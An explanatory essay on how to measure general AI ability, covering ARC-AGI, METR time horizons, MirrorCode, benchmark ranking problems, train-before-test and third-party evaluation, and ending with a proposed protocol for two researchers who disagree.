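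The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't assume their subjects solve a problem the way an adult would. As a caution, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out correct answers with his hoof by reading his questioners' posture, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

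Human categories therefore work well as a checklist. If a system can't learn anything new after its release, it lacks an ability that people have. The categories are much less reliable for predicting one ability from another. A person who passes a planning test can usually plan other things, but evaluators have to check that separately for a machine.

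## What do tests graded by novelty or by task length show?

Ability profiles are scaled by differences between people, while two other series of tests grade the tasks themselves. ARC-AGI consists of tasks designed to be new to every system, and METR orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Both are meant to avoid the main weakness of exams, whose questions leak and whose scores soon reach the maximum.

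### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet set out the idea behind ARC-AGI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. A developer can get almost any amount of skill at a single task by writing the knowledge into the program or supplying enough training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. In simplified form, his definition is

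$$\text{intelligence}=\text{average over tasks of }\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the information it gets from practice. By this measure, a program that masters an unfamiliar game after ten rounds is far more intelligent than one that needs ten million rounds to reach the same skill.

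The full definition measures these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the information in question. No general method exists for finding that length, so nobody can calculate a real system's intelligence from the formula, and a benchmark has to control priors and experience more crudely. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, also raises a doubt about the definition itself. It accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it.

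### Puzzles on a coloured grid

Chollet's paper came with 1,000 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. In one puzzle, the "before" grids have crooked green lines on a black background. In the "after" grids, every black area that the green squares enclose has turned yellow.

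The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as recognising objects and counting small numbers. This controls for prior knowledge, because knowing law or chemistry doesn't help. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which limits how much experience a system can draw on, at least within the puzzle.

Solim LeGris and colleagues reported in *H-ARC* (2024) that online workers solved an average of 64% of the public evaluation puzzles, and that at least one worker solved nearly every puzzle. The best program in the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle.

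ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format but made the puzzles harder, with rules that interact or depend on context. Its makers wanted to stop systems from succeeding through sheer computation, as some had on ARC-AGI-1. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the leading models initially scored in the low single digits. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%, according to Aguilera Briones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a limit for competition entries of $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Across the series, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found more than thousandfold differences in efficiency between systems with similar accuracy, which accuracy scores alone would not show.

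### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels build on earlier ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also changed the scoring to action efficiency, which it defines as the number of moves a player needs to solve a new environment on first contact. Each move gives the player some experience, so counting moves is closer to Chollet's definition than counting the percentage of correct answers. To set a human standard, the ARC Prize team tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some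 people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

Early results were dismal for AI. A few weeks after GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came out, their scores were 0.43% and 0.18%, as ddxgz (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, noted with surprise. By September the benchmark was nearly solved:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
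| Early AI results | About 20% | Low single digits | Under 1% |
| AI above 90% | December 2025 | By July 2026 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The November scores come from the results page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series. Ten models listed there scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that is probably the benchmark's practical ceiling.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* analyses the breakthrough in September. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With the adapter that brought its best score to 99.9%, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The ARC Prize team had expected the number of moves to continue to distinguish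 people from AI, because a machine might need far more exploration even when it won.

Astra was much less efficient with money. Its best run cost $18,817 and included fewer than the full 135 games, so it averaged more than $139 per game. The human testers received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. More reasoning lowered the cost of the standard runs and raised their scores, from $49,791 and 35.2% with no extended reasoning to $26,098 and 62.7% at the highest setting.

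### Did the models learn to learn?

A near-perfect score could mean that a system learns new things efficiently, or that its developers have prepared it for one kind of puzzle. If ARC-AGI-2 had measured a general ability to learn, models that did well on it should have coped fairly well with ARC-AGI-3. Many did not:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
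| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the grid puzzles, but one scores nearly thirty times as high as the other on the games. Differences in the software around the models may explain some of this gap. The games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles don't. Still, success on the grid puzzles probably didn't reflect a learning ability that carries over to any new task.

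An earlier sign of familiarity with the format came in late 2025, when the ARC Prize team noticed that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data evidently included ARC puzzles, so it had more to draw on than the few examples in the prompt, though this doesn't prove that it had memorised the answers.

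The same problem can affect ARC-AGI-3, because action efficiency counts only the experience a model gets inside a game. A developer could train a model on 100,000 games it made itself before the test, and the model's score would not count that practice. People can also prepare the software around a model in advance. In July 2026, when Opus 5 was at 30%, a system called Tycho, built around an existing model, scored 100% on the public games at a cost of $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho's designers could play those games themselves. Astra's results are more convincing because they come from games the public had not seen, although testing required sending the games to OpenAI's servers.

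Aguilera Briones's broader objection is that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize partly agrees. It considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games are predictable and have fixed goals. It defines AGI much more broadly, as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

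Astra's success is good evidence that it can learn the rules of a small unfamiliar game. The strongest evidence of broader competence would be its score on the first day of a new format, before developers could prepare for it. Both times ARC Prize released a harder version, leading models scored near zero at first.

### How METR measures length

METR's scale is easier to explain to an employer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

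METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With $t$ for the human time, $h$ for the 50% horizon and $b$ for the steepness, one can write the curve as

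$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b(\ln t-\ln h)}}.$$

Suppose a model's curve has $h=4$ hours and $b=1$:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

The 50% horizon is 4 hours and the 80% horizon is 1 hour. A steeper curve with $b=2$ would have the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 2 hours, so an employer can't judge from the 50% horizon alone how reliable a model is on shorter jobs. On the original curve, the 99% horizon would be only 2.4 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

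A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

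METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. Debugging a complex system is closer to what METR means by a long task. Each repair reveals problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones, so errors can compound.

### A trend with several revisions

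In March 2025 the horizon of the leading models was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The graph of this trend became famous. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks, which probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The estimated trend therefore depends on which tasks are used, even when the models are the same.

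Errors in the human times affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating those times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because someone who gives up would have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

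Doublings in task length do not represent equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used a model in which the relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI could be curved. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

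Progress in 2026 was faster than forecast. In January Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best model's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update, which used longer tasks, put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 48-fold in about 18 months. At the original rate it would have reached about five hours.

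### Where METR's tasks run out

A model's time horizon is hard to measure unless the model fails some of the long tasks. Cotra reported that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours. That left too few failures to estimate its horizon precisely, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

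Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them; the rest were estimates. November's longer tasks ease the shortage, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of METR's own account that the abilities models need for AI research and development are growing fast and "getting harder to measure".

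METR says its tasks are also much "cleaner" than most paid work, because they come with full instructions and a clear standard of success. Like new hires, the people it times know no more about the project than the AI does. An experienced employee who already knows the code would often be faster. METR expects horizons in different kinds of work to range over several orders of magnitude, and its study of whether maintainers accept AI-written code found a similar gap.

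In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that the task horizons he extrapolated from METR's results, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own staff's work and 41 times as long as those Google observed in its staff's work. He inferred his estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which is a more serious problem for forecasters.

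### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests AI systems on tasks beyond the end of METR's January scale. The AI has to rebuild 25 existing programs, from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages, without seeing their code. It can run each original program, read the documentation and look at some example tests, but it can't use the internet. A rebuilt program counts as a solution only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, including hidden ones, which make up about a third of the total.

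Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, narrowly missing the formal standard. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. One run on a larger program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the full benchmark came out in mid-2026, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out later that year, so 56% probably understates what AI can do now. Scores on Epoch AI's current leaderboard are not comparable with the 56%, because it uses only the 15 larger programs and gives each attempt up to seven days.

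The model did weeks of work here, although its predecessor's horizon was about 12 hours. The two results are compatible because one success on one program isn't a 50% success rate, and the estimate of human time has a wide range. The set-up also helps. Unlike most people with a month-long project, the model has a perfect specification, since it can check the original program to see what the new one should do. It can also test its work at any moment, so it can catch an error before building on it.

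The programs are open source, so models may remember parts of the code. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt some programs they did not seem to remember, and failed to rebuild others that they did seem to remember. Memory therefore can't explain all of the results, though it may have raised the scores.

### What each scale would miss

ARC-AGI-3 requires minimal prior knowledge and gives no instructions to any player. Its games are short enough that human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session. METR grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person, but those tasks can closely resemble ones in the model's training data. A model might complete a five-hour task because it can work through new problems for a long time, or because it has seen many similar programs.

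In the spring of 2026, Opus 4.7 could rebuild gotree but scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games ordinary people can solve. Someone who knew only its programming results would have expected far too much of it in an unfamiliar setting, while the ARC-AGI-3 score alone would have made it seem almost useless. Conversely, the contest programs of 2025 solved up to 24% of ARC-AGI-2 on a tiny budget but could not have fixed a bug. A system that learned every short game immediately might still lose track of a project after an hour, and ARC-AGI would not detect this.

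Astra does well on both scales, so their results for the best models no longer differ so sharply. But both rely on tasks with a definite right result that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that for its November update, METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Experts must read every attempt to produce such ratings, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

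## How could researchers with different methods agree on shared evaluations?

Researchers can reasonably read GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign of general ability or as the result of practice on similar games. Judging whether a system could pass a test without general ability requires a theory of what general ability is and how far clever engineering can get without it.

Researchers can agree on a test result and still draw different conclusions from it if they disagree about how likely a narrow system was to pass. Suppose two researchers both think a generally competent system would pass a certain test 90% of the time, but one thinks a narrow system would pass 5% of the time and the other thinks it would pass 80% of the time. If both start out thinking a system is equally likely to be general or narrow, and it passes, the first should become 95% confident that it is general, but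 the second only 53%.

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) gives an example of theory influencing the choice of test. The researchers reworded each benchmark question in 20 ways and tested seven small models. On one task, the smaller of two Qwen models outscored the larger on the original wording, as did the smaller of two Gemma models, but the larger models scored higher on the new versions. The paper notes that the models' sizes would lead one to expect this order. That is a sensible reason to trust the new versions more, but it would be circular in a study of whether size improves ability.

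### What evaluators want from a test

Some disagreements arise because people want different things from a test. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, sorted more than 125 papers into six approaches:

| Approach | Share of papers | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 57% | Compare systems on the same tasks | Leaked questions; results tied to one set of tasks |
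| Exploratory | 14% | Test a hypothesis about how a system thinks | Narrow tests that are hard to combine |
| Construct-oriented | 12% | Measure an underlying ability | Depends on theories of human psychology |
| "Evals" | 10% | Find unsafe behaviour | Finding no flaw doesn't prove there is none |
| Verification and validation | 8% | Guarantee a level of safety or reliability | Needs a deeper understanding of the system than anyone has of language models |
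| Real-world impact | 3% | Measure effects on people who use the system | Slow, and needs human participants |

The shares are only a rough guide to the field, because the team deliberately chose varied papers and counted a few of them twice.

A model might recommend the right dose of a drug in 997 of 1,000 cases. Someone who builds benchmarks would report 99.7% and compare it with other models' scores. A safety tester would study the three errors and try to provoke more, while a researcher interested in real-world impact would want to know whether nurses catch such errors. These people could argue about whether the model is "good" even if they agree on everything it did.

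Ambiguous vocabulary also makes agreement harder. Burden and colleagues note that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to release, while businesses use the same phrase for tests of whether it can take over a task. The standard of evidence differs too. Stanford AIMS's *Compass and Certificate* observes that a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot first. A regulator often has to decide before anyone has used the system, and companies will optimise for whatever test it writes into the rules.

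### Agreeing on tasks but not on methods

The Knoxville group's 2012 roadmap offered shared scenarios and let each team choose its own approach, but it left open which achievements should come first and how much each should count.

The choice of tasks can decide which model wins. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 55 models on different combinations of these tasks and found that almost 60 out of 70 rankings differed on the top three. Two teams that agree to measure language understanding could therefore each pick four reasonable tasks and announce different winners.

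Which model does better can also depend on the difficulty of the questions. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes a test of whether models follow formatting instructions, in which one model could beat another on hard questions and lose to it on easy ones. The paper recommends a framework based on estimands, which are exact statements of the quantity a study is meant to estimate. Researchers using a shared scenario would therefore agree on the range of tasks, their difficulty and their weights before anyone sees a result.

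### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Psychologists have a practice called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and commit to predictions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted it as an alternative to angry exchanges of articles. He had found in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. In 2023 they reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and found that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off for an unhappy minority.

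Agreeing on predictions in advance does not always settle a dispute. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness did this for a brain-imaging study of 256 people, published in 2025. Some predictions of each theory failed, but neither side gave up its theory. A prediction puts a theory at risk only if the theory's supporters have agreed that the theory implies it.

AI researchers have begun to adopt parts of this practice. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, an initiative to build agreement on evaluation practices, as functionally a pre-registered protocol, meaning one that researchers fix publicly before collecting data. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which accepted entries until 30 November 2026, asked teams to write programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The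 organisers checked the predictions against unreleased answers using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The penalty for a forecast of 80% is 0.04 if the system was right and 0.64 if it was wrong, so overconfident forecasts score badly.

The best-known public commitment about general competence is a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 on ten tasks:

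- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
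- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. A completely separate system for each task is not allowed, though some tailoring is. Both men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel of judges they both accept will decide, and it can count a task that nobody has attempted if success would have been feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

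If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. Taken literally, these odds favour Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%. But both have promised to donate the money in any case, so the result affects only who picks the charity. They say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and advise readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

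The bet has just over a year to run. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed early forecasters on the prediction site favouring Marcus by 83% to 17%. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a good sign for Brundage on video games, although those games are small and turn-based. Claude Opus 4.7's reconstruction of a 16,000-line program comes close to the coding task, but Claude could consult the original program instead of working from a description. Brundage needs a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery even if AI succeeds at all seven of the other tasks. He could put forward OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as the discovery, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts and how much people contributed.

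The main weakness of the bet is that "Pulitzer-calibre" has no agreed test. The agreement is also one-sided, because Marcus and Brundage both accept that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality but don't say what success on six would mean. Very few people could write a prize-winning novel, so a system that failed to do so could still be as general as most people.

A bet can avoid judges by relying on a published statistic. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The winner will be much easier to determine, but the result will be harder to interpret, because slow growth might mean either that AI lacked general competence or that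 laws and human bottlenecks limited its effect.

### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can do well on a test because its developers prepared it for that kind of question, even if they never used the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating, but it makes models hard to compare, because a critic can always attribute a higher score to more preparation.

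Moritz Hardt's group proposes to remove this objection by training every model for a benchmark before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) used 61 open models and 24 benchmarks that come with separate training questions. They trained a copy of every model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and then gave each copy that benchmark's test.

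To compare rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of $\tau$ means that the benchmarks agree on a fraction

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

of the pairs. Without practice, the average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically agreed on about 76% of pairs. With practice it was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two maths benchmarks, which one might have expected to agree anyway, went from 0.55 to 0.84.

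The share of variance that the first principal component explained also rose, from 70% to 86%. This suggests that some of the apparent variety in models' abilities comes from unequal preparation, which matters to the dispute over whether they have one general ability or many. However, the first component may largely reflect scale, since it rose with the computing power used in training and the largest models had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the leading models could behave differently.

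Researchers may also disagree again over which practice material to use, because the choice can change a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on a set of 500 problems varied by over 16 points depending on the source. They propose a method that needs only one solved example. After training on that example, the model attempts each test question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards its most frequent answer, without using the correct answers. Changing the solved example altered the result by less than a point.

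Specially trained reasoning models had led their original versions by about 27 points on average, but most of that lead disappeared with this preparation. This supports the view that special training often makes a model familiar with a task without improving its reasoning. But models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so the explanation doesn't cover every case.

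Train-before-test can be hard to apply because developers of commercial models often don't let outsiders train them, and many benchmarks have no training questions. It measures how well a model could perform after training, which is useful to someone choosing a model to adapt. But someone who thinks general competence means coping with tasks one has not practised would have a deeper objection, that the training removes what they wanted to measure.

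### Agreeing on the order of models

Hardt also proposes relying on rankings and giving much less weight to scores. The essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Part of the evidence comes from the rebuilt ImageNet test, where scores fell by more than ten points but the order hardly changed. *ImageNot* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Researchers built a dataset of noisy pictures from the web that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They trained the main programs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

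If this held for language models, two researchers could disagree about what 74% on an exam means and still agree that one model is better than another. Hardt himself doubts that it does. The ImageNet programs all trained on the same pictures and did a single task, whereas language models have different training data and take many kinds of tests. Quanta Magazine, introducing an October 2026 interview with him, reports that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

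Combining many tests into one ranking creates another problem, familiar from voting theory. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses on a third. If each model gets a point for every rival it beats on each test, A leads by 2 to 1. Now add two weak models that lose to both A and B on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 points and A gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. According to Hardt's essay, adding weak models has the same effect on popular benchmarks.

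Rankings also depend on the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 1,000-question tests from one large collection in four different ways, 100 times each. The overall ranking stayed broadly similar, but some models changed places. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) recommends replacing a single ranking with a small portfolio of rankings, such as one for creative writing in Portuguese and another for technical accuracy in Turkish. That would suit users, but there would no longer be a common answer to which model is best.

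Rankings also can't show by themselves whether a system is generally competent, because the best of ten narrow systems is still narrow. An employer wants to know how much of a job a model can do, as well as whether it beats its rivals. To support claims about how much a model can do, researchers need a scale whose levels have a meaning that doesn't depend on which models are being compared. ADeLe's ratings of what each question demands are one candidate.

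### Letting a third party hold the test

If neither side trusts the other to write or mark the questions, an outside tester can do it. The tester can also keep the questions secret, test every system under the same conditions, and publish results that a company would rather withhold. Sharing tests also saves money. A participant in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says new benchmarks now cost millions of dollars to build.

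*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that third parties can't directly measure how much of a test was in a model's training data, and that most developers publish no figures on this.

Independence is another difficulty, because evaluators need access that only the AI companies can give. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many doubts about the field's science and independence. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They say that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, that no payment should depend on the findings, and that evaluators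 should have full editorial control. They also ask companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This is important here because even an independent evaluator has its own theory of what to test.

Governments have made the most progress in testing together. In November 2024, ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a pilot that month, members documented how each had tested the same model and discussed how the differences affected the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They also ran the tests on two software platforms to see how well the tools worked together.

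*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. All three were meant more to improve testing methods than to rate particular models.

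In December 2025 the network met in San Diego with companies and technical organisations and reached what NIST (2026), the US standards agency, calls a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. NIST's AI centre had drafted practices for benchmark tests and released them for public comment, and NIST says the consensus reflects much of that work. In February 2026 the network published the points of agreement and the open questions in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), followed in July. The first section after the introduction covers how to define an evaluation's objectives and select tests to meet them.

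The ten governments' institutes have agreed on good ways to run automated tests. That is an achievement, but they are still far from agreeing on which result would show general competence. Governments are also not entirely neutral, since NIST says its centre will use the discussions to advocate for US interests.

### A protocol for two researchers who disagree

Two researchers could combine the best parts of these approaches. Suppose Nina thinks leading language models can use their skills together in almost any kind of task, while Omar thinks they can do so only in kinds of task that were common in their training data. The numbers below are invented.

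Researchers who use different methods could begin by replacing "general" with a claim they can test. The claim is that if a model can do each part of a task separately, it will succeed at the whole task about as often when the kind of task is unfamiliar as when it is familiar.

After the model's release, an outside group writes a familiar set and an unfamiliar set of tasks, and each task requires three skills. The familiar set includes jobs such as checking invoices and repairing software. The unfamiliar set might include running a shop under invented tax laws, or planning deliveries among islands whose distances apart change with the tide. Before testing begins, Omar may veto any kind of task he thinks resembles the model's training, and Nina may veto any kind she considers a trick. Neither may later use those objections to explain away the result.

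The group tries the two sets of tasks on people and adjusts them until people do equally well on both. It then tests the model on each part of every task separately and counts only the tasks for which the model can do every part, keeping at least 400 in each set. Tools, time and instructions are the same for both sets, and someone reads the transcripts for signs of cheating. Programs mark the answers where possible, and people mark the rest. Hardt's essay explains that an AI judge would be of limited help because, when the model is as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human marks.

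The group also pays an engineer, on a fixed budget, to try to pass the test with a collection of narrow programs. If these programs score about as well as the model on the unfamiliar set, a system can pass without the ability in dispute, and both researchers discard the test. This gives them evidence on the question where their theories differ.

**The predictions.** Nina and Omar each state how likely they think it is that the model's success rate will drop by a given amount on the unfamiliar set:

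| Drop on unfamiliar tasks | Nina | Omar | Reading they agree on in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 70% | 10% | Favours Nina by 7 to 1 |
| 10 to 20 points | 20% | 25% | Hardly favours either |
| Over 20 points | 10% | 65% | Favours Omar by 6.5 to 1 |

The sets are large enough for these bands. If the model succeeds on 85% of the familiar tasks and its true drop is 5 points, the measured drop would exceed 10 points by chance only about one time in thirty.

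If Omar starts out 80% sure that he is right and the drop is under 10 points, his confidence should fall to about 36%. He doesn't have to concede, but he can no longer say he expected the result. Nina can't conclude from a small drop that the model can do physical work or learn a job over several months, because they didn't test those abilities. If the drop is over 20 points, Nina should lower her confidence by a similar factor. She can't explain the drop by saying the model merely lacked a skill, because they tested each part separately.

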